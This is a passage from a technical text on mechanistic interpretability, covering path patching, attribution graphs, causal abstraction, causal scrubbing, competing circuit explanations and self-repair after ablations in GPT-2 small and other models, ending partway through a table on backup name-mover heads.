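Total and direct effects support different claims. A head that only redirects the attention of later heads, as the S-inhibition heads mostly do, can have a large total effect and hardly any direct effect. A researcher who looked only for heads that directly raise the logit of "Mary" would miss it. A head with a large direct effect and a small total effect does write the answer, but the network can produce the answer without it, probably because later components compensate for its loss.

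Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which components the graph includes. Wang and colleagues, for example, count paths through MLPs as direct. Direct effects also depend on how the experimenter handles the final normalisation step, which divides the stream by a number that depends on the size of the whole stream. Changing A's output therefore rescales what all other components have written, unless the experimenter keeps the divisor from the clean run. The direct effects of different components on a logit add up exactly when that divisor is kept, but generally not when it is free to change.

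### One edge or one whole path

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that most circuit studies intervene on each edge separately. Edge patching changes what one component receives from another, then lets the receiver's new output spread through the rest of the network. The score therefore covers every path that begins with that edge. After the MLP in the second layer of GPT-2 small, information can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it, in each of the ten remaining layers. Even ignoring token positions, that makes 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, paths to the output.

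Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, score whole paths instead. Their method, Isolating Path Effects, tracks the change in the message that each component passes to the next. For a path from a through b and c to the output, let f be the function each component computes and x its input in the original run. The changes are

Δa = −f_a(x_a),
Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b),
Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c).

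Only Δc enters the final residual stream. These equations remove the path's contribution. To replace it with the contribution from another input x′, one sets Δa to f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a) and leaves the other two equations unchanged.

Brunello and colleagues say that existing path patching, unlike their method, IPE, ablates sets of paths that share edges. This is true of edge patching, but the framework of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also lets an experimenter corrupt a single copy of the input, which gives the same result as replacing one path in IPE. IPE's main addition is an automatic search that starts at the output and extends a path backwards only if the part found so far has an effect above a threshold.

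The search relies on the assumption that a complete path contributes no more than its last part. This can fail when contributions cancel. For example, if two inputs push component c in opposite directions, removing c's whole output might change nothing. The search would then stop there, even though removing the path through either input alone would change the answer.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also submitted their circuits to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where a higher score means that a circuit of a given size performs better.

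| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen2.5, IOI | Qwen2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| IPE, path replaced | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| IPE, path removed | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Isolating paths did no better than edge patching here, and did much worse on Qwen2.5. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few edges in the larger model. The benchmark is also a poor test of path patching because it accepts only scores for edges, so they gave each edge the summed scores of the paths that contain it. This discards the information that path patching is meant to provide. The comparison on GPT-2 small between removing a path and replacing the information it carries is more informative. Both interventions used the same kind of paths and input, but they led to circuits of very different quality.

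### What freezing takes out of the question

Freezing a head's attention weights blocks every path through its queries and keys but leaves the paths through its values open. The experiment can then test which information reaches the output given where the heads attend, but not why they attend there.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, uses this restriction on a large scale. Its method draws "attribution graphs" for single prompts, and was tried on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Without correction, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The method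 therefore adds correction terms for the prompt under study, so that all activations and outputs match the original model's exactly.

They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps. The direct influence of one feature on another is then linear, and the edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s · w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w sums over all the routes from s to t through skip connections and frozen attention heads. Routes through other features appear as separate edges. The weights of all edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation, the number from which its activation is computed.

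The effects of removing features are not additive in this way. A transcoder feature is active only if its pre-activation exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and two incoming edges have weights of 3 and 2. Together they activate the feature, but removing either one switches it off, so each removal has the same effect even though the edges differ in weight.

The frozen attention patterns leave a more serious gap. Ameisen and colleagues state that their graphs account for the information that moves between positions but not for why the model moved it. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths begin at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", while "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mostly through its effect on attention patterns, which the graph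 omits. By the same reasoning, such a graph for the IOI task would leave out much of what the S-inhibition heads do. A missing edge in an attribution graph therefore doesn't show that one part of the model has no influence on another.

An exact match on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can diverge from it farther away. They test the graphs by perturbing features and checking whether other features and the output change as predicted. The results mostly agreed qualitatively with the graphs.

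Such tests involve another choice about what to hold fixed, because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers. Suppose an experimenter suppresses a feature's contributions to the MLP outputs in layers 3 to 6 of the original model. If the MLPs in layers 4 to 6 recompute, they respond to the change in layer 3, and part of that response may duplicate changes the experimenter is already making there. Holding all four MLP outputs at their stored values plus the intended change avoids this duplication. It also prevents the MLPs inside the range from responding to one another, so the experiment can test the graph's predictions about MLP features only from layer 7 onwards.

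### From several paths to a mechanism

Even exact path effects don't simply add up, because two paths that meet at a nonlinear step interact there, just as two components do. Suppose A affects the output directly and through B, which copies A. If the output is max(A, B), corrupting either path alone changes nothing, while corrupting both brings the output to zero. If the output is AB, corrupting either path alone brings it to zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the PIE and the pure direct effect are both path-specific effects measured from the corrupted run. INT, the rest of the total effect, belongs to neither set of paths.

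The effects of different paths can also cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a layer that writes roughly the negative of what the skip connection carries. Corrupting either path alone has a clear effect, but corrupting both changes almost nothing, so testing whether a set of paths is unimportant requires corrupting the whole set together.

An experiment on induction heads by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows how claims about separate paths can mislead when combined. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a model can predict "athan" by finding the earlier "N" and copying what followed it. According to the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head in the second layer attends to the token whose mark matches the current token. The researchers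 turned this account into three claims about which paths matter for the induction heads' inputs. On their scale, a claim scores 0% if it is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100% if the model's loss is unchanged on every example.

| Claim | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Values depend only on the token at the attended position | 64.1% |
| Queries depend only on the current token | 48.7% |
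| Keys depend only on the previous token head | 53.3% |
| All three together | 28.2% |

Each test restricts one kind of input and leaves the other two intact, so none of them supports the complete account. When all three restrictions were applied together, the account explained less than a third of what the heads do. Adding paths raised the figure to 73.5%. Some of the added paths let the heads use several recent tokens instead of one, and others allowed for a head that also copied words likely to recur in any context. The model was very small even by 2023 standards, but the example is still a good reason to test a mechanism as a whole.

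Claims about successive links can be combined if each step passes on exactly the change that the previous step produced. Path patching tests this directly, so one more experiment per chain can show whether an effect carries from one arrow to the next in the IOI circuit.

A set of paths that passes a joint test may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that contains a majority reproduces the output perfectly, whatever the other components do. Passing the test therefore supports the claim that these paths suffice on the inputs tested, but not that they are the only ones that contribute to the behaviour.

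## Testing a proposed algorithm as a whole

In an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, each of three claims about induction heads looked better alone than the complete account they were meant to form. We can test a complete hypothesis by working out what it predicts when many patches are applied together and checking whether the network behaves that way, instead of scoring each part separately. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing are two methods for turning such a hypothesis into experiments.

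### Causal abstraction

In causal abstraction, the hypothesis is a small algorithm, H. An alignment connects H to the network, L, by assigning each variable of H a group of activations and a rule for reading the variable's value from them. Activations that belong to no group count as irrelevant. *Causal Abstraction* shows that every alignment combines three simplifications: ignoring some activations, treating a group of activations as one variable, and treating many activation patterns as the same value.

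The alignment yields two translations. One, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then reading off the variables of the algorithm H must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on H. The two results must agree on every variable of H, including the intermediate ones.

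In practice, the reading rule covers only activation patterns that some input produces, so the inserted values must come from runs on other inputs. The experiments are therefore interchange interventions, which Geiger and colleagues were already using in 2021. The rule is also built from runs on inputs, with the pattern at a location on the input (4, 5, 6) standing for the value that the algorithm computes on (4, 5, 6). If two inputs produce the same pattern but the algorithm gives them different values, the hypothesis fails before any intervention.

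### One swap, then two

The earlier hypothesis was that a network computes (x + y) + z by adding x + y, stored at location A, to z, stored at location B. If so, running it on (1, 2, 3) with A's activation from (4, 5, 6) should give 9 + 3 = 12. If the network instead stored x at A and y + z at B, the output would be 4 + 5 = 9, so this swap can rule out that alternative. Without the swap, both algorithms give the correct sum for every input, so testing outputs alone would never distinguish them. As Stanford AI Lab notes, networks can have perfect accuracy on a task and still fail interchange interventions.

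Taking B's activation from (7, 8, 5) should give 3 + 5 = 8, and making both swaps in one run should give 9 + 5 = 14. Now imagine a network that also stores a copy of both numbers at a location C, which the hypothesis ignores, and whose output is

Y = A + B − (A − C₁)(B − C₂),

where C₁ = x + y and C₂ = z.

| Run on (1, 2, 3) | A | B | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
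| A from (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| B from (7, 8, 5) | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Both swaps | 9 | 5 | 14 | 2 |

The last term of the formula is zero as long as A or B matches the copy, so this network passes every possible single swap. It fails when both differ from the copy. The algorithm only adds A and B, so its cross-interaction is zero, but the network's is 12.

The reasoning applies beyond this contrived network. When neither location feeds the other, double swaps include single ones as a special case, because taking B's activation from the original input amounts to swapping A alone. Passing all the double swaps therefore guarantees passing the single ones, but not the reverse. If the algorithm had a third variable, triple swaps could reveal failures that double swaps miss. In a chain, where one location feeds the other, single swaps remain necessary, because a joint swap fixes the later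 variable and so can't show whether it responds correctly to the earlier one.

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This accuracy depends on which swaps they include. If x, y and z are random digits from 0 to 9, the network in the table passes all single swaps but only about 16% of double swaps, those where the new value equals the old one at A or B. A test with 95 single swaps for every five double swaps would give an accuracy of about 96%, which looks like strong support for a false hypothesis. The measure also compares only outputs, so it is weaker than the full requirement.

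Joint tests soon require a lot of computation. *Causal Abstraction* works through a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of original and source inputs for a single swap and 531,441 for a double swap. A network with hand-set weights passed every test. Researchers could not tell from the weights alone whether a network trained on the same task used this algorithm, but they found that it did after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer. For larger networks, researchers can test only a random sample of swaps.

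### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis by replacing activations while keeping the value of every variable in the hypothesis the same. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. An interchange intervention instead changes a variable's value to test whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

On the input (1, 2, 3), for example, the addition hypothesis implies that we can replace A's activation with the one from (0, 3, 9), because the first two numbers also add up to 3. B's activation can come from any input that ends in 3, and C's from any input at all. The output should still be 6. In the network above, however, taking C's activation from (7, 1, 9) changes the output to 6 − (3 − 8)(3 − 9) = −24. Scrubbing exposes the error because it also replaces activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant,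 whereas the swaps in the table did not replace C's.

In a deeper network, a component's activation depends on earlier components, which the hypothesis may also describe. Causal scrubbing therefore unfolds the computation into a tree, with a separate copy of the input for each path, as in path patching. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a random reference input.
2. For each component that feeds the output and matters according to the hypothesis, draw a new input on which the algorithm gives the corresponding variable the same value as on the reference input.
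3. Draw one further input at random, and take the activations of all the other components that feed the output from a run on it.
4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the reference input for its component, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds that component, until every branch reaches the input.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork and measure the loss, which is the network's error.
6. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

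A single run can thus mix activations from many inputs. Redwood Research tested a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and its most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs at once. The score was

(shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss),

where "shuffled loss" is the loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means that the network did no better than with shuffled answers.

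The hypothesis made three claims. Claim 1 was that three attention heads pass the relevant information to the output. Two of them check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of opening and closing ones, and the third checks whether a parenthesis ever closes before it has opened. Claim 2 specified where the first two heads get their information, and claim 3 did the same for the third head. Claims 1 and 2 together scored 88%, claims 1 and 3 scored 84%, and all three scored 72%.

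More specific hypotheses tend to score lower because they permit more replacements. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single block permits none, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. Two scores are therefore comparable only if their hypotheses explain the same amount.

It is less clear how good a score of 72% is. A few months later, one author admitted being confused about whether such scores meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. In a later comment, an author still considered the score the most reasonable measure of its kind by a wide margin, and saw no simpler way to score a whole explanation with one number than to apply every intervention at once. But the same author doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, and said these results had helped persuade the team to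 give up interpretability research. Both comments suggest judging explanations, or methods that use a network's internals, by practical tasks, such as using an explanation to construct inputs that make the network fail.

### How errors cancel

A false or incomplete hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing if its errors offset one another. Suppose a network's score of 5 is the sum of 5 from a known mechanism, 2 from one we have overlooked, and −2 from components that restrain the known mechanism. If scrubbing removes the last two contributions, the score remains 5, and a hypothesis that includes only the known mechanism looks complete. Redwood Research gives the negative name movers in the IOI circuit as a real example of restraining components. Ignoring them will make a hypothesis appear to explain more of the behaviour than it does.

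Correlated errors can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. Suppose two components always add identical noise, each with a variance of 1, so the total noise has a variance of 4. Scrubbing that draws the two activations from different inputs removes the correlation, and the total variance falls to 2. This reduction in noise may improve the scrubbed network's performance, which can conceal damage elsewhere.

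The data set also limits what scrubbing can test. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't determine which of them a component detects, because the same replacements are allowed either way. If only one input has a given property, no other input can replace it. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this changes the scrubbed performance most. In the first example, the adversary could add the restraining components. The score would then drop to 3, showing that the hypothesis was missing something with a positive effect.

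### How many explanations pass

A hypothesis that passes every test might not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in two ways.

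In one search, they ran every possible circuit alone, with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with the gates before it, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The number gets so high because even a single neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 0.6. The activations give no reason to prefer either threshold, and the number of possible interpretations multiplies with each additional neuron.

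The other search began with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested one algorithm of each form and found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They listed 56 formulas for XOR, so testing all of them might have found more alignments. But they define accuracy separately for each variable, and swapping several variables at once might eliminate some of the 159.

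As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. But the totals may also overstate the disagreement, because under the study's definition two explanations conflict even if they place the same algorithm in slightly different sets of neurons.

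XOR is a very simple task, and a network with spare capacity can represent its few intermediate values in many ways. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. This suggests that networks trained on more tasks have fewer rival explanations, though even the networks with six gates had only two inputs.

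Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger MLP to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search the whole network, but in its last layers, which were only three neurons wide, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This result concerns circuits rather than alignments, and they chose the narrow layers to make the search possible. Nobody can list all the rival circuits in a language model, but researchers can check a proposed circuit against explicit criteria. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues set out to do this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

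### What a flexible alignment can do

An alignment may combine activations instead of assigning whole neurons to variables, which makes a match easier to find. For example, a network's hidden layer might copy x, y and z, and its output neuron might add all three in a single step. This network never computes x + y, but we can describe its hidden layer by the coordinates (x + y, y, z), which contain the same information. To perform a swap, we convert the layer to these coordinates, replace the first one and convert back.

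For the input (1, 2, 3), the coordinates (x + y, y, z) are (3, 2, 3). Replacing x + y with its value from (4, 5, 6) gives (9, 2, 3), which translates back to x = 7, y = 2 and z = 3. The network then outputs 12, matching the algorithm (x + y) + z. Swapping z at the same time also works. With the coordinates (x, y + z, z), the same layer passes every test for x + (y + z). Both alignments are linear and exact for all numbers, but each suggests an intermediate sum that the network doesn't compute.

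Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, under assumptions they consider reasonable. We then learn nothing about the network from finding a map that works. Most published studies avoid this problem by using linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks represent features linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear.

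Allowing only linear maps may overlook information that a network encodes in some other way, but lifting the restriction leaves no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit. *Causal Abstraction* opposes building linearity into the theory, citing "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks as a case where linear maps may not be enough. It treats the choice of units as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute. Sutter and colleagues' result makes that defence hard to accept without some other limit on the maps, because every hypothesis would pass the experiments if the maps were unrestricted. A linear map is a sensible default, but the copying network shows that even an exact linear match doesn't prove that the network computes the variable in question.

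### Choosing among the survivors

Restricting the maps reduces the number of rival explanations but may still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the explanations to one. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out.

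Experiments on small XOR networks in 2026 illustrate what this can achieve. The experimenters treated each candidate subcircuit as one large component, the rest of the network as its surroundings, and patched one or the other:

| Score | Patch | Result if the subcircuit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean subcircuit into the corrupted run | The behaviour returns |
| Necessity | Corrupted subcircuit into the clean run | The behaviour disappears |
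| Completeness | Clean surroundings into the corrupted run | The behaviour does not return |
| Independence | Corrupted surroundings into the clean run | The behaviour remains |

Several subcircuits scored perfectly on both sufficiency and necessity. A single set of neurons scored highest only when the experimenters patched the surroundings to measure completeness and independence. The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean subcircuit with corrupted surroundings, so their scores would always agree if every activation were held fixed. They can differ because the unpatched part recomputes its activations. The four scores still didn't determine which connections belonged to the best subcircuit, because all versions with the same neurons scored equally.

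Testing explanations on new inputs can rule out some of them. An alignment map that has only memorised the right answers should fail on inputs it wasn't fitted to, which is a good reason to keep some inputs for evaluation. But this test can't decide between the two alignments of the copying network, because both hold for every input. Different kinds of new input can also favour different candidates. In one of the small XOR networks, trained without noise, one subcircuit coped better with noisy inputs, while another did better when the experimenters multiplied the inputs, for example replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10). The training data had not determined what the full network should do with such inputs, so a subcircuit's agreement with the network on them is weak evidence that it is the right mechanism.

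One can also accept that several explanations are equally good. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which involve different underlying entities but give identical predictions. If the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that reliably makes this possible may be good enough, although patches to combinations of activations can succeed for misleading reasons. Claims about the mechanism should then cover only what the surviving explanations share. For the copying network, they share the claims that the hidden layer carries all three numbers and that the output is the sum of those numbers. They differ on which two numbers the network adds first, when in fact it adds all three at once.

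## Group knockouts in language models

A group knockout ablates several components in one run, usually ones that seem to do the same job. Such experiments have repeatedly changed conclusions drawn from patching one component at a time. The best-documented case is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where a knockout revealed eight heads that earlier tests had missed.

### The name-mover knockout

Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure how strongly each head affects the output directly, rather than through other heads. The three name movers raised the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" the most. To check whether they had missed any heads of the same kind, they then ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

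When they repeated the path patching with the name movers ablated, they found other heads writing the answer. They kept the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

The path patching showed that the name movers write the answer in the intact network, so a researcher who ran only that experiment would have expected the task to fail without them. But the network can still produce the answer after the knockout, and a researcher who saw only that result might have dismissed the name movers as unimportant.

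### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness can't reveal missing backups. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who found only one of them would still get a perfect faithfulness score. They therefore proposed a completeness test, in which the circuit and the full network should still agree after an experimenter removes the same heads from both. Let F(S) be the average logit difference when only the heads in S are working, M the set of all heads and C the circuit. For any set K of circuit heads, the incompleteness score is

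|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|,

where C \ K means C without K. In the example, removing the circuit that the researcher found leaves nothing of C, but the network still has its second circuit, so the score is large.

Wang and colleagues could not test all 67 million subsets of the 26 heads, so they tried random sets, whole groups such as the name movers, and sets built greedily to maximize the score. The random sets and whole groups gave small scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. The circuit therefore predicts how the network responds to the knockouts a researcher would naturally try, but not to every knockout.

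They also tested minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to affect the circuit's score when some set of other heads is missing. All 26 passed, each changing the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low bar, because they could choose a different set of missing heads for each head they tested.

A simpler circuit, with no backup or negative name movers and fewer heads in some other groups, came within 0.1 of the network's logit difference, while the full 26-head circuit came within 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have seemed the better explanation, even though it was less complete. Knocking out random sets of heads and whole groups showed what it was missing, although the greedy search found similarly large failures in both circuits.

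### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". They then ablated one whole layer of attention heads or one MLP at a time, replacing its activations with those from other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

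For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer reduced the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect a reduction at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers may also depend on the ablated layer's output. After ablating an attention layer, McGrath and colleagues often found that a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. In one example, layer 20 made up for part of the loss of layer 18. Late MLPs lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

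In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their shares changed with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs. At that layer, a linear fit of compensation against the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance, so the response is unlikely to be random disruption.

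Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would make robustness useful.

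### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads while models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, processed text from a general training dataset. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

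If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The analysis focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, the network might restore almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. Even if the network restores 70% on average, it may restore much more or less on a particular prompt.

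Some of this compensation involves no change in the output of any later head or MLP, but comes from the divisor in the final normalisation step. A head that helps to predict the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as other components, so ablating it shrinks the residual stream and the divisor with it. Everything else in the stream then counts for more. For a head with no later heads or MLPs to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda derive

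change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · ℓ + (S/S′) · Δ,

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, ℓ is the original logit and Δ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that ℓ is 12, Δ is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so a 2% change in the divisor has offset nearly half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after limiting the figure for each token to between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere they describe it as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different fraction. They say the estimate shows the mechanism exists but is not precise.

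Individual MLP neurons can also compensate for an ablated head. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

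### Evidence from later studies

These models are now old and small, and researchers have since looked for self-repair in other models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds it in the Pythia, OPT and Llama families. The amounts can't be compared directly because the experiments did not equalise the contribution removed from each model. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on IOI examples increased the self-repair of head 9.9, at first steadily and then with an abrupt change. Fine-tuning may have strengthened the backups, or it may have increased the head's direct effect, which would leave more to repair.

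*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies circuits in four models that process whether something is animate, removes each circuit and searches the remaining connections for a backup. The circuits found in this second search had faithfulness close to zero. The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup that is large and diffuse or that needs a different search objective. Removing an entire circuit may also disable earlier components that a backup depends on, whereas the name-mover knockout left such components in place.

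### Why ablating 144 heads costs less than ablating 26

Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the IOI knockouts on 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the clean prompt's template but used three unrelated names. The researchers replaced each ablated head's output at every position.

| Heads ablated | Loss of logit difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
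| All 144 heads | 3.68 | ±0.15 |
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 | ±0.14 |
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 | ±0.08 |

Ablating the circuit alone did more damage than ablating every head in the network, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Shi and colleagues had observed a similar pattern when they removed edges instead of heads.

The figure for all 144 heads helps explain why. Only attention heads move information between positions, so if every head produces its corrupted output, no information about Mary or John reaches the end of the sentence. The average logit difference should then be near zero, which means it must have been close to 3.68 before the ablation. Ablating only the circuit lowers it by 4.75, to roughly −1.1, so the network then favours "John", the wrong name.

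The 118 heads outside the circuit supply that preference. While the circuit is intact, they help, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, ablating them raises it by 1.08. The difference between these two effects is the cross-interaction (xINT) of the two groups:

−1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52.

These heads are therefore relevant, but whether they help or harm depends on the state of the circuit, so their contribution isn't fixed at 1.44. We can't tell from the totals which of the 118 heads are responsible. "John" occurs twice in the sentence, so heads that copy names regardless of grammatical role might favour it, but testing this would require ablating smaller groups.

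The loss of 1.44 is also much larger than the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues measured for their circuit, but the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues inserted averages over many corrupted prompts, and they selected heads at particular token positions instead of treating each head as a unit.

### Heads that each ranking misses

The same reanalysis measured every head separately, once by denoising (PIE) and once by noising (NIE). The interaction (INT) is the difference between PIE and NIE. The ranks below order the 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

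| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
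| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 restores more of the answer to the corrupted run than any other head. Yet corrupting it in the clean run lowers the result by only 0.294, because the rest of the network offsets most of the loss. Ablating Head 9.6 even improves the average result, although this head moves the right name to the output. Keeping only the heads with the largest positive NIE would therefore leave out Head 9.6, one of the three name movers.

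Ranking by NIE also places the four backup heads that resemble name movers too low, between 15th and 128th, compared with between 4th and 12th by PIE. Ranking by PIE places the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads too low. All nine are in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is by PIE.

This second failure occurs because the corrupted prompts contain neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring a name mover's clean output inserts the answer. Restoring a previous token head inserts only information that helps to locate a repeated name, so the name movers still have no "Mary" to copy. Previous token heads need other clean components to affect the answer, so almost all of their effect is interaction.

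The PIE also varied considerably across prompt pairs. Its standard deviation was larger than its average for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, so a head's average PIE is a poor guide to its role on a single prompt.

### What the backup heads respond to

To find out which heads stand in for the name movers, one can ablate all three and measure the backups again. The first column of numbers below gives each backup's NIE in the clean run. Adding the backup's cross-interaction with the name movers, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured, gives its effect once the name movers are ablated.

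| Backup head | Behaviour | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
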